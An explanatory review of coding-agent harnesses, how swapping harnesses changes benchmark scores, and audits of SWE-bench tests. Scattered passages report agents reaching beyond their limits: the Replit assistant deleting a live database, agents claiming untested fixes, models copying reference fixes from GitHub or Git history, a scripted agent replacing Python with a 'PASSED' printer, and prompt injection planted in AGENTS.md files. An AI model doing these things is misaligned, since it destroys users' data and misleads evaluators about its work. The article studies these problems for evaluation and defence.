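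Claude Code and Codex CLI use a model to review risky actions. Claude Code first applies fixed patterns, then has a model estimate the risk. If neither settles whether to allow the action, it asks the user. In Codex CLI, a reviewer called Guardian examines commands that would otherwise need the user's approval. If Guardian gives no usable answer in time, the harness refuses the command. OpenHands has the agent rate the risk of its own actions. It can also combine this rating with fixed checks and use the highest risk rating, which seems sensible because an agent that misunderstands a command may well misjudge its risk too.

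All these methods depend on predicting what a command will do. Hermes removes quotation tricks before it looks for dangerous patterns, and OpenCode analyses the command's syntax, but the text of a command may reveal little about its effect. For example, the effect of `python cleanup.py` depends on what is in the file.

A *sandbox* limits what a command can do, however the command is written. On Linux, Codex CLI makes the file system read-only except for chosen folders and can cut off the network. It also protects the `.git` folder, which contains the project's history, even when the agent may write to everything around it. Gemini CLI has a similar sandbox and removes passwords and access tokens from the settings that commands can read. OpenHands can use a container. Claude Code offers a sandbox, but the user has to turn it on.

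Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Aider and Pi have no built-in sandbox. OpenCode has more than half a million lines of code, so small size does not fully explain the omission. According to Pi's documentation, Pi leaves one out because users might mistake a partial sandbox for real protection. Users who want isolation can add an extension.

Even a good sandbox must let the agent change the project, so it does not block the divisible-by-four patch. OpenCode, Mistral Vibe and Hermes save snapshots that let a user restore damaged files. Snapshots would not restore a live database like the one the Replit assistant deleted.

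### Sub-agents

Nine of the eleven systems, counting an extension for Pi, can give part of a job to a *sub-agent*, which runs its own loop with its own context window. Barbaste and colleagues found that the systems mostly use sub-agents for exploration. A sub-agent might open 30 files to find every use of the month table, then return only its conclusion to the parent agent.

The harness controls how much of the parent agent's context a sub-agent receives. Codex CLI can pass on the parent's whole conversation or just the last few turns, leaving out intermediate tool calls and reasoning. Hermes gives the sub-agent a description of its goal and none of the parent's history. This uses fewer tokens, but if the description omits a requirement, such as keeping the names of public functions, the sub-agent has no way to find it out.

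Sub-agents also need limits on their permissions, since a sub-agent could otherwise get around its parent's limits. Hermes never gives a sub-agent a tool that its parent lacks, and by default it also withholds the tools for starting more sub-agents or contacting the user. In OpenCode, sub-agents inherit the parent's prohibitions but not its permissions. Claude Code refuses any action by a background sub-agent that would require the user's approval, because the sub-agent cannot ask for it.

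A sub-agent usually returns a short report, which has much the same weakness as a summary after compaction. The parent agent receives the answer without the searches behind it. Suppose the sub-agent reports that only `dates.py` contains the table of month lengths, but it never searched a second folder that has a copy. The parent may then fix only one of the two copies.

Sub-agents can also increase token use. Barbaste and colleagues cite Anthropic's multi-agent research system, which used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic's engineers cautioned that most programming tasks have less work that can be done in parallel than research does.

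Omnigent, which the data company Databricks released in June 2026, coordinates whole harnesses from different vendors. Barbaste and colleagues call it a *meta-harness*. It can run Claude Code, Codex CLI, Cursor and others under one set of rules, which it enforces partly through each product's own extension points. In its main example, a coordinating agent based on Claude Code writes no code and distributes tasks among six vendors' harnesses. Its prompt requires an agent from a different vendor to review each change, which might catch more errors if models from different companies make different mistakes. The software doesn't enforce this requirement, but it does limit the number of agents started and the damage they can do.

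### Instructions, skills and hooks

Projects can give an agent standing instructions in a text file, usually `AGENTS.md`, or `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code. The harness finds the file and adds its contents to the model's context. The date library's file might include "Run all tests before finishing" and "Do not rename public functions". Larger projects can have more of these files in subfolders. Codex CLI joins the files from the top folder down to the current one, while OpenCode loads a nested file when the agent reads a file near it.

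A rule is probably safer from compaction in such a file than in the conversation. OpenCode, for example, includes the top-level file in its system prompt, the fixed instructions at the start of the context, which return unchanged after compaction. An attacker who can add one of these files to a repository can also use it to give the agent instructions. Hermes scans the files for signs of prompt injection and blocks the entire file if it finds any.

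*Skills* are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of work such as preparing a release. Most harnesses show the model only each skill's name and description, and load the rest when needed. Nine of the eleven systems support skills, but Rombaut cites a study of 2,926 repositories by Galster and colleagues in which skills and settings for sub-agents were rare.

The model may not follow an instruction or a skill. A *hook*, which is a program that the harness runs at a fixed point such as before each tool call, gives firmer control because it can block the action. For example, a hook could reject any edit that renames a public function. Nine of the eleven systems have hooks.

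Prompts can also describe controls that do not exist. The tool description that OpenCode gives the model says an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that tracks which files the model has read.

### Checks before the agent may stop

In a plain loop, the model decides when the work is finished. Hermes can override that decision with a guard that Barbaste and colleagues call *verify-on-stop*. If the agent changes code and then gives a final answer without fresh evidence that the code was checked, the harness makes it continue. In an optional OpenHands mode, a second model reads the record of the run and either accepts the result or sends it back for more work. Codex CLI and OpenHands also support hooks that run when the agent stops, which a team could use to run its test suite.

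These guards address a common, basic failure in which an agent reports a fix it never tested. They do not improve the tests, so the divisible-by-four patch still passes if no test covers 1900.

### Two absences and three months of change

Barbaste and colleagues examined roughly four million lines of code and found no harness that runs on a general agent framework such as LangChain or AutoGen. These frameworks provide ready-made loops, tools and memory, but every developer in the sample wrote their own loop. Barbaste and colleagues think developers want to see exactly what goes into the prompt, and that hidden errors are too harmful when an agent edits real code.

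They also found no system that searches code by meaning with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent what a passage is about. The agents use text search, file names and the structure of the code. One likely reason is that code changes constantly, so an index of embeddings would soon be out of date. At least one other coding agent, Moatless Tools, does search this way. The study did not test whether embeddings would help.

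Eight of the systems were also in the study's April edition, which allowed a comparison over three months. Codex CLI grew from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million and adopted Claude Code's hook names. In April, two of the four model companies' harnesses had read-only planning modes, and by July all four did. Mistral Vibe removed its rule against using `git commit` and began telling the model how to use it, while Codex CLI's newest prompts no longer mention commits at all. A team that tested an agent in April may therefore have been using a rather different one by July under the same name.

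### From mechanisms to success rates

The findings on Claude Code are the least certain. They rest on a copy of its source that circulated in March 2026, and the released program has changed since. Barbaste and colleagues also used Claude Code to analyse the systems and draft the paper, then checked the findings against the code. An analysis this large can contain errors. The April edition, for example, misidentified the language of Codex CLI's permission rules.

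A correct reading of the source code does not establish how well a mechanism works, or even whether it is switched on. Hermes, for example, can detect an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action, but by default it only adds a warning and lets the agent continue. Measuring how often Guardian approves a destructive command, or how many wrong patches verify-on-stop prevents, requires running the agents.

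## Experiments that keep the model fixed and change the harness

To measure how much a harness helps, researchers give one model the same tasks in different harnesses. In 2024, Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, first with SWE-agent's commands and then with only a Linux shell. The model solved 18% of the tasks with SWE-agent's commands and 11% with the shell. Both prompts included a worked example. Removing it lowered the shell agent's score more, to 7.3%, while SWE-agent's fell to 16.3%. SWE-agent's edit command seems to have mattered most, because the agent solved only 10.3% of the tasks without it.

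GPT-4 Turbo often failed at edits, so a better editor could help it a lot. Experiments from 2026 use stronger models, and their results conflict. Changing the harness moves the resolve rate by more than 20 percentage points in some experiments, but in others it makes no more difference than running the same agent twice.

### Spreads of up to 27 points

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose assistants such as OpenClaw and Hermes on 350 GitHub issues from 43 repositories. In the June version, harnesses running the same model differed by up to 27.4 points, close to the 29.4 points between nine models in one harness. A September version covers seven harnesses and three models, averaging three runs of each pairing, and its largest gap is 24.3 points. The table below gives the resolve rates for six of the harnesses. It omits the seventh because that harness had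 adapted itself to the tasks it was then graded on. The last column shows the total cost of a run divided by the number of tasks solved.

| Harness | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Cost per solved task with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 73.1% | 62.8% | 81.7% | $0.13 |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% | 60.9% | 79.8% | $0.18 |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% | 58.3% | 76.1% | $0.37 |
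| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1% | 56.8% | 76.5% | $0.15 |
| nanobot | 68.7% | 52.5% | 79.6% | $0.28 |
| GenericAgent | 62.9% | 38.5% | 71.5% | $0.05 |

Much of the spread comes from GenericAgent, whose developers aimed for low token use. Without it, the largest gaps shrink to 4.4, 10.3 and 5.6 points. Hermes came first with all three models, but led OpenClaw by only 1.9 points each time.

Epoch AI, a research group that benchmarks many models, found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software developers checked by hand.

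### Swapping the harness and repeating the run

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that most harness comparisons rest on one run of each model-harness pair and so cannot separate the harness's effect from chance. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeated runs of every model with nothing changed. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted 447 of the other tasks.

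On the 45 hard tasks, changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, or about six. Rerunning the same model and harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. A harness with particular strengths should beat other harnesses on the same tasks in repeated runs. Liu and Han checked this for two models and found 12 cases in which two harnesses had different outcomes on the same task in both runs. The same harness succeeded both times in five cases, and the successful harness changed in seven, which is about what chance would produce.

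On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over the four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. A single run could still be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run, but in the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap on that run alone.

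Small samples make this worse. Liu and Han calculate that a test on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) used only 50 command-line tasks, running two models once each in three harnesses. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose, an open-source agent, and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. That eight-point gap is four tasks, and its 95% interval runs from zero to 18 points. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the harnesses differ.

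But chance does not explain every result. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two harnesses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode solved 27 of 45 in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. OpenCode was clearly worse with one model and probably better with another. Chance is also an implausible explanation for the 24-point gap that Zheng and colleagues found, since they averaged three runs on 350 tasks.

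### Telling an agent to write tests

A harness also includes its prompt, and many prompts encourage the model to test its work. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, changed this instruction in mini-SWE-agent and little else in the prompt. With the standard prompt, models differed a lot in how often they wrote tests: GPT-5.2 created a test file in 2.4% of 500 tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created one in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Chen and colleagues told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner to write none.

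GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks under both prompts. Gemini 3 Pro solved five fewer when told to write tests. When told not to create new test files, DeepSeek solved nine fewer and Kimi 13 fewer, or 2.6 percentage points. None of these differences was statistically significant. The ban on new test files removed only part of the agents' checking, because they could still run the repository's existing tests and many of the test files they wrote mainly printed values for the model to inspect.

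The effect on input tokens was larger. Kimi used 49% fewer without new test files, and DeepSeek used 33% fewer. But the experiment does not show that writing tests is useless, because Kimi's 95% interval includes a loss of as much as 6.4 points and each condition had only one run per task. GPT-5.2's total did not change, but it gained 27 tasks and lost 27 others. Those 54 changes are 11% of the tasks, which is in the range that Liu and Han saw from reruns of other models.

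The quality of the tests probably matters more than whether the agent writes them. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a system where one agent writes tests and another uses the results to improve its patch. With GPT-5.6 in both roles, this raised the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 85.7%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark in several programming languages, the rate rose only from 61.6% to 62.3%. Feedback from the real fail-to-pass tests would have raised it to 73.4%. A weaker Qwen model did worse with its own tests and better with GPT-5.6's tests. In the date library, a test that wrongly expects 29 February 1900 to be valid would push the agent towards the divisible-by-four patch.

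### Small context windows

A harness can make a large difference when the model's context window fills up. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of a harness called Yuj. One keeps the whole conversation in the context window and ends the run when the window is full. The other starts shortening old tool results once the window is half full. It leaves the latest four results intact and keeps only the beginning and end of earlier ones, halving the permitted length each time a result's age doubles. It also prompts the model to try a different approach when it repeats a failing command, and corrects a few predictable command errors.

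With a window of 20,480 tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 43 of 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in the plain configuration and 72 in the other. Three further models also improved with the same settings, including Devstral, which went from 22 solved tasks to 53. The advantage shrank as the window grew:

| Context window | Solved with full history | Solved with shortened results |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 of 169 | 72 of 169 |
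| 43,008 tokens | 76 of 169 | 87 of 169 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 of 169 | 101 of 169 |

On 316 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the number solved rose from 31 to 72 with a tight window but barely differed with the widest one (101 and 99). Each configuration ran only once per task, but gains this large that recur across models are unlikely to be due to chance.

Part of the gain comes from letting the agent keep working. In the tight window, the agent with shortened results took about twice as many turns and used 80.7 million input tokens, compared with 37.8 million. Per solved task, it used about 1.1 million tokens, compared with 0.9 million. Lewis also compared the method only with a harness that stops when the window is full, whereas most production harnesses compact the history in some way. Switching between two harnesses that compact should therefore make a smaller difference.

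Even a harness without compaction may lose little performance. mini-SWE-agent has none, and in Liu and Han's experiment 11 of its 45 runs with Qwen3.8-27B overflowed the context window, mostly on tasks that the model also failed in the other two harnesses. Context limits thus explain Lewis's result well, but not the gaps between harnesses that all manage their context.

### Weaker models

Weaker models may depend more on the harness. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex CLI and in Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a terminal. The full model solved 50.5% of tasks in Terminus-2 and 54.7% in Codex CLI, a gap of about four points. The gap was about 12 points for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini (38.3% and 50.7%) and about 15 for nano, the smallest version (37.4% and 52.1%).

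*EverydayBench* (2026) shows a similar pattern on 77 everyday computer tasks outside software repositories. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 32% of the tasks in Codex and 13% in the Qwen Code harness, while the stronger GPT-6 Sol completed 39% and 32%. Zheng and colleagues found their widest gap with Qwen 3.6-flash, the weakest of their three models. Epoch AI also concludes that the harness matters more for weaker models.

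Liu and Han's data fit this less well. On the larger task set, the score of the weakest model they tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, varied by less than five points between harnesses, while that of the stronger Qwen3.8-27B varied by nine. A weak model therefore does not guarantee a large harness effect. Weak models may recover less easily from awkward tools or unclear instructions, in which case the effect would depend on whether the harness has these problems.

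A harness also has less room to help at the top of the range. Across Liu and Han's three harnesses, Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 93% and 95% of the easier tasks and between 36 and 38 of the 45 hard ones.

### Faulty connections

Some measured differences come from the adapter, the software that connects a harness to a benchmark. Zheng and colleagues tested OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 through two adapters. The simpler one had the model write its patch as text, in a format that requires exact line numbers and surrounding lines. A patch for `dates.py` with a correct leap-year rule may still be impossible to apply if its line counts around the month table are wrong. With this adapter, 69.1% of the patches could not be applied, and the resolve rate was 19.3%. The other adapter let the model edit the files and then exported the changes itself. Its resolve rate was 71.2%.

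This 52-point difference is larger than any gap between harnesses in the same experiment. Zheng and colleagues used the better adapter for their main comparison, so this fault does not explain their results. But anyone who sees a harness score very badly should first check how many of its patches could be applied.

Smaller faults are easier to miss. In Liu and Han's runs with Qwen3.8-27B, some responses reached the length limit. Claude Code then asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. On the larger set, 34 OpenCode runs ended this way, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han reran the affected tasks with a higher limit, OpenCode's successes rose from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts. The rise is just short of statistical significance, but it suggests that the limit caused some of OpenCode's deficit. This would lower the harness's published score, even though a user could correct the setting.

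The companies that serve a model can cause similar errors. Epoch AI found that some providers returned empty or incomplete responses, or refused requests because of rate limits. It found these faults on other benchmarks, but they would also affect a harness comparison whose runs used different providers.

Faults can also raise a score. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the actual fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. Without this precaution, a harness with a better web tool could appear better at programming.

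### Harnesses tuned to one vendor's model

Codex CLI and Claude Code may work best with their makers' own models. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) ran two models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each in its vendor's harness and in OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 77.4% in Claude Code and 71.4% in OpenCode. GPT-5.4 solved 78.4% in Codex and 64.2% in OpenCode. They ran each pairing only once, but GPT-5.4's 14-point gap is larger than chance would normally produce on 500 tasks. In OpenCode, GPT-5.4 also typically took 14 steps instead of 24, and a larger share of its actions failed.

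One likely cause is that a model handles some tool formats better than others. *kw-bench* (2026), which tests office work, describes how vendors' harnesses can hinder other companies' models. Codex's patch and search tools expect a format that the other models in the test could not use at all. Claude Code turns PDF pages into images, which Claude can read well but which can burden another model. Training can also make a model depend on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on one harness's trajectories lost up to 29 points in another.

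But a vendor's own harness is often no better for its models than other harnesses. On Liu and Han's hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code, and on the others it did about two points better. In Zheng and colleagues' table, DeepSeek's harness ranks fourth of six with DeepSeek's own model. On patent work, *PatentAgentBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol did best in Claude Code and Claude Opus did best in Hermes. CAIS measured 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 in the plain Terminus-2 harness, above the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. Vendor tuning probably explains some large gaps, such as GPT-5.4's in OpenCode, but it does not predict which harness will work best with a given model.

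CAIS's results for the GPT-5.4 family could reflect vendor tuning, model size or both, since the better harness came from the same company as the models. Separating the two effects would require running small and large models from several vendors in each harness.

### Tokens per solved task

Harnesses with similar resolve rates can use very different numbers of tokens. Vats and Golev divided the tokens used in all runs, including failed ones, by the number of tasks solved. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task, OpenHands 841,000 and OpenCode 1.15 million. OpenCode's figure was about 40 times Goose's, and the ratio was much the same with MiniMax M2.5.

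The factor of 40 is probably too high. Goose solved 24 of the 50 tasks with Qwen and took about 18 turns per task, so its token figure works out to roughly 750 per turn. That is very little for an agent that has to resend its instructions and history each turn, so Goose may not have counted everything the model processed. Vats and Golev say differences in token accounting may be one cause of the gap. Tokens also differ in price, because providers charge much less for text they have already processed.

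Liu and Han applied each vendor's list prices and found smaller differences that depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the cost per solved task differed by no more than 5% among the three harnesses.

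Some of the cost comes from fixed text that the harness sends with every call, which is 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But the harness with the least fixed text is not always the cheapest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took an average of 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and the longer history more than cancelled the saving from the shorter fixed text.

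A harness that costs less per solved task can also fail more often. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GenericAgent cost about five cents per solved task, compared with 13 cents for Hermes, but its solve rate was ten points lower. The saving is worthwhile only if someone can find and redo the extra failures cheaply. The harness may also affect how easy failures are to find. By Vats and Golev's classification, OpenHands produced 14 plausible but wrong solutions over 100 runs, while Goose and OpenCode produced none. Goose more often stopped when it was stuck.

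### Comparing agents as pairs

A ranking that names only the model can mislead, because the same harness can help one model and hold back another. In CAIS's runs, GPT-5.4 nano solved 52.1% of tasks in Codex CLI, while the full GPT-5.4 solved 50.5% in Terminus-2. A leaderboard that listed these two results by model name alone would rank the smallest model above the largest.

Epoch AI considers a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent usually good enough for comparing models, but says that finding out how much a model can do requires leading products such as Claude Code. Even when all models run in the same harness, it may suit some better than others, so their ranking may not hold with a different harness.

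The harness version also matters. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. It reran key models and by default no longer shows the older results beside the new ones. Because all three changed at once, the rise does not measure the effect of the harness alone. Newer versions do not always help. Liu and Han cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues in which 35 consecutive releases of one harness brought no significant gain on a fixed model and nearly doubled token use.

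A team choosing an agent would learn the most by testing the exact pairs of model and harness it is considering on its own tasks, with the settings it plans to use. Liu and Han recommend rerunning at least one configuration unchanged. If the date library's maintainer finds that one agent fixes 20 of 45 old bugs and another fixes 23, the first might well fix 23 too when run again.

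## Benchmarks graded by hidden tests, and the audits of them

A resolve rate is only as accurate as the hidden tests that determine it. Most hidden tests come from real projects, where developers wrote them to confirm one fix and had no reason to allow for other solutions. Since 2025, several teams have audited the tests in SWE-bench Verified and its intended successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and found many that reject correct patches and many that accept wrong ones.

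### From a merged pull request to a graded task

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python repositories and turned 2,294 of them into tasks. Suppose the date library's maintainer has merged a pull request that corrects the leap-year rule and adds a test for "2024-02-29". It would become a task in four steps:

1. *Select the pull request.* It qualifies because the maintainer merged it, it resolves an issue and it changes the test files.
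2. *Split it.* The changes to test files supply the hidden tests. The other changes are the reference patch.
3. *Run the tests before and after.* The tests run on the old code, then again with the reference patch in place. The results sort the tests into fail-to-pass, such as the one for "2024-02-29", and pass-to-pass. If no test goes from failing to passing, or the software does not install, the pull request drops out.
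4. *Grade the patch.* A program applies the agent's patch, runs the hidden tests and reads the results from the printed log.

This takes little human work, so it can yield thousands of tasks. But no step checks whether the issue mentions everything the tests require, or whether the tests would catch a plausible wrong patch. In the example, no test covers the year 1900.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI kept after human review. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company worked with software engineers in 2024 to check 1,699 tasks for vague issues and for tests that might reject valid fixes. Three engineers reviewed each task independently.

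*SWE-Bench Pro*, by Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), mostly at the data company Scale AI, made more thorough changes to how the benchmark is built. The team took tasks from pairs of consecutive commits (saved versions of a project), so a task no longer depended on a well-written issue. People wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task, and also listed any function or class names the tests expected. For the date library, the list might include "Add a function called `is_leap_year`". Reviewers also removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad. The team left out changes of ten lines or fewer, and the average reference patch edits 107 lines in 4.1 files, compared with 33 lines in 1.7 files for SWE-bench.

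To limit contamination, Deng and colleagues used private code bought from start-ups and public code under *copyleft* licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They expected these licences to discourage AI companies from training on the public code. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public, 858 are unpublished and reserved for a later check, and 276 use the start-ups' code. In the first results, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks but only 15.7% of those from start-ups. Contamination or harder code could explain some of that gap.

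### Four ways a score can mislead

Some tests are too strict and reject patches that resolve the issue as written. One task in Verified is to add type information to the diagrams produced by Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the reference patch adds but the issue never mentions. A patch that draws the diagrams correctly but has no function of that name fails with an import error. A related fault occurs when one pull request fixes several issues. A SymPy task describes one bug in a function that finds modular roots, but its tests also cover two more bugs that the same pull request fixed. OpenAI often saw models fix the described bug and fail on the others.

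Other tests are too weak to catch a wrong patch. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes another SymPy task, in which SymPy wrongly detected imaginary coordinates in an ordinary point and raised an error, but only when automatic evaluation was switched off. An agent called CodeStory wrote a patch that disabled the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. The patch passed the tests, but it also made SymPy accept points whose coordinates really are imaginary.

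Contamination can help a model pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and a guess that hidden tests would check it.

The agent may also find the solution while it works. When Scale AI revised SWE-Bench Pro, it found that a frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). The 114 it no longer solved make up almost 16% of the public set.

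An agent can pass without solving the task even when its network access is blocked. CAIS found agents using Git commands to look up the fix in the repository's history, which contained later versions of the code. To stop this, it gave agents a new history with a single commit. Dan and colleagues scripted an agent that wrote no code for the task and instead replaced the Python program in its container with a script that printed "PASSED". The old grading setup gave it full marks.

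Such shortcuts can distort rankings because models take them at different rates. AI Engineer (2026) published a summary of a talk by Datacurve, the company behind a competing benchmark. According to the summary, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover a fix from Git history 25% of the time, compared with 18% for Opus 4.7, about 1% for Gemini models and zero for GPT models. The summary does not give the number of runs or how many attempts succeeded.

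### Errors that partly cancel

False rejects lower a score and false accepts raise it. Let *s* be the share of tasks that an agent truly solves, *r* the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and *a* the share of wrong patches that they accept. Then

observed rate = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a

The first term counts correct patches that pass, and the second counts wrong patches that pass. With s = 0.6, r = 0.1 and a = 0.3, the observed rate is 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66. The score is only six points too high, but if a maintainer merged every passing patch, 12 of every 66 merged patches, or 18%, would be wrong.

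The same tests would understate a better agent's success rate. If s = 0.9, the observed rate is 0.81 + 0.03 = 0.84. The two agents' true success rates differ by 30 points, but their benchmark scores differ by only 18. Even a perfect agent could score no more than 90%. As agents improve, they produce fewer wrong patches that weak tests might accept and more correct patches that strict tests might reject, so false rejects matter more.

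The formula treats *r* and *a* as the same for every agent, but contamination can make them differ. A model that remembers `get_annotation` will have fewer correct patches rejected by the Pylint tests than a model that has never seen those tests.

### Wrong patches that pass

Wang and colleagues tried to measure false accepts among 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, written by the agents CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so they first ran all the tests in each repository. On average, 7.8% of the passing patches failed at least one of the other tests. This correction alone lowered the agents' resolve rates by 4.5 percentage points.

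Wang and colleagues then built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that pass with either the agent's patch or the reference patch, but not both. It found a difference for 29.6% of the patches. An agent's patch can differ from the reference and still be correct, because the issue may not specify the behaviour in question, so they examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

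From this they estimate that about 11% of the passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by roughly six points. The estimate counts only patches that were definitely wrong. If all 51 undecided patches were also wrong, the share would be around 31%. In the formula, *a* is the share of wrong patches that pass the tests, so the 11%, which is a share of passing patches, has to be converted. The three agents resolved 58.5% of the tasks on average. If about 6.4 of those points came from wrong patches and the tests rejected no correct ones, the agents wrote 48 wrong patches per 100 tasks, and *a* was about 0.13 (6.4/48).

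Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, also used a model to write extra tests, and had two people review any disagreement with the reference patch. One task, from the Python charting library Seaborn, requires a function to handle missing data in either of two inputs. The original test removes data from both at once. Yu and colleagues added a test with data missing from only one, and a patch that had passed the original test crashed on the new one.

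An audit of SWE-bench Verified found 26 tasks with inadequate tests. On those tasks, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed were wrong. The audit also found a bug in the program that reads the test logs. The program looked for test names on a single line, so when a log entry ran over two lines, it could record a description as the test's name. Fixing this revealed 79 mistakes, which overlapped slightly with the first 92. Together, the two corrections changed the rank of 24.4% of the leaderboard's entries and left the top two agents tied.

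UTBoost probably missed many weak tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a later method that strengthened the tests for 251 of Verified's 500 tasks, compared with ten for UTBoost on the same measure. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, note that the SWE-ABS tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, and that all 30 agents changed rank. However, the new tests for 53 tasks fitted the reference patch too closely and had to be corrected. When a model writes tests to catch more wrong patches, it can easily write tests that also reject correct ones.

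### Correct patches that fail

A failed test does not show whether the patch or the test is at fault. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compare each task's instructions with its fail-to-pass tests. They counted a task as too strict if both models predicted that its tests would reject some reasonable correct fixes. On tasks that human reviewers had already classified as fair or unfair, this method caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones.

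It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified, or 23%, although people had screened that set for this fault. In one of them, Django's date selector crashes when a request contains a very large year. The issue requires only that it not crash, but the test requires it to return the text "0-0-0". The top 30 agents solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others.

The flagged tasks might just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model relax the strict parts of the tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% passed. Counting those that passed as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the top 30 agents, raising their scores by 7 to 12 percentage points. That would put *r* at very roughly 0.1 for these agents.

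Some of those patches may still be wrong, because relaxed tests can let errors through. For comparison, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. The much higher rate on flagged tasks suggests that many of the original tests were unfair, but the 12 points are an upper estimate.

Datacurve reports from its own audit that the tests in SWE-Bench Pro produced 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. Both figures appear to be shares of all the trials Datacurve reviewed, unlike *a* and *r*, which are error rates within separate groups of patches. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that about a third of the verdicts were wrong, which matches the sum of the two figures. If they were rates within separate groups, the overall error rate would be between 8% and 25%. On that reading, 25% of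 the trials were correct patches that failed and 8% were wrong patches that passed, so the observed pass rate was 17 points too low.

Datacurve uses this audit to promote its own benchmark, and its description of Pro is not entirely accurate. It refers to "single-file changes", whereas Deng and colleagues report an average of 4.1 files. However, the audit's finding that false rejects outnumber false accepts matches what the formula predicts for strong agents.

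### Solutions learned in training

Training data is harder to audit than tests because the companies that train models rarely publish it. OpenAI therefore had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each Verified task for up to 15 turns, varying its prompts to draw out details. All three models reproduced parts of some reference patches. Given only the identifier of one Django task, Gemini described the issue, the new code and the exact line numbers. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI did not report how many tasks were affected or how much the exposure had raised the models' scores.

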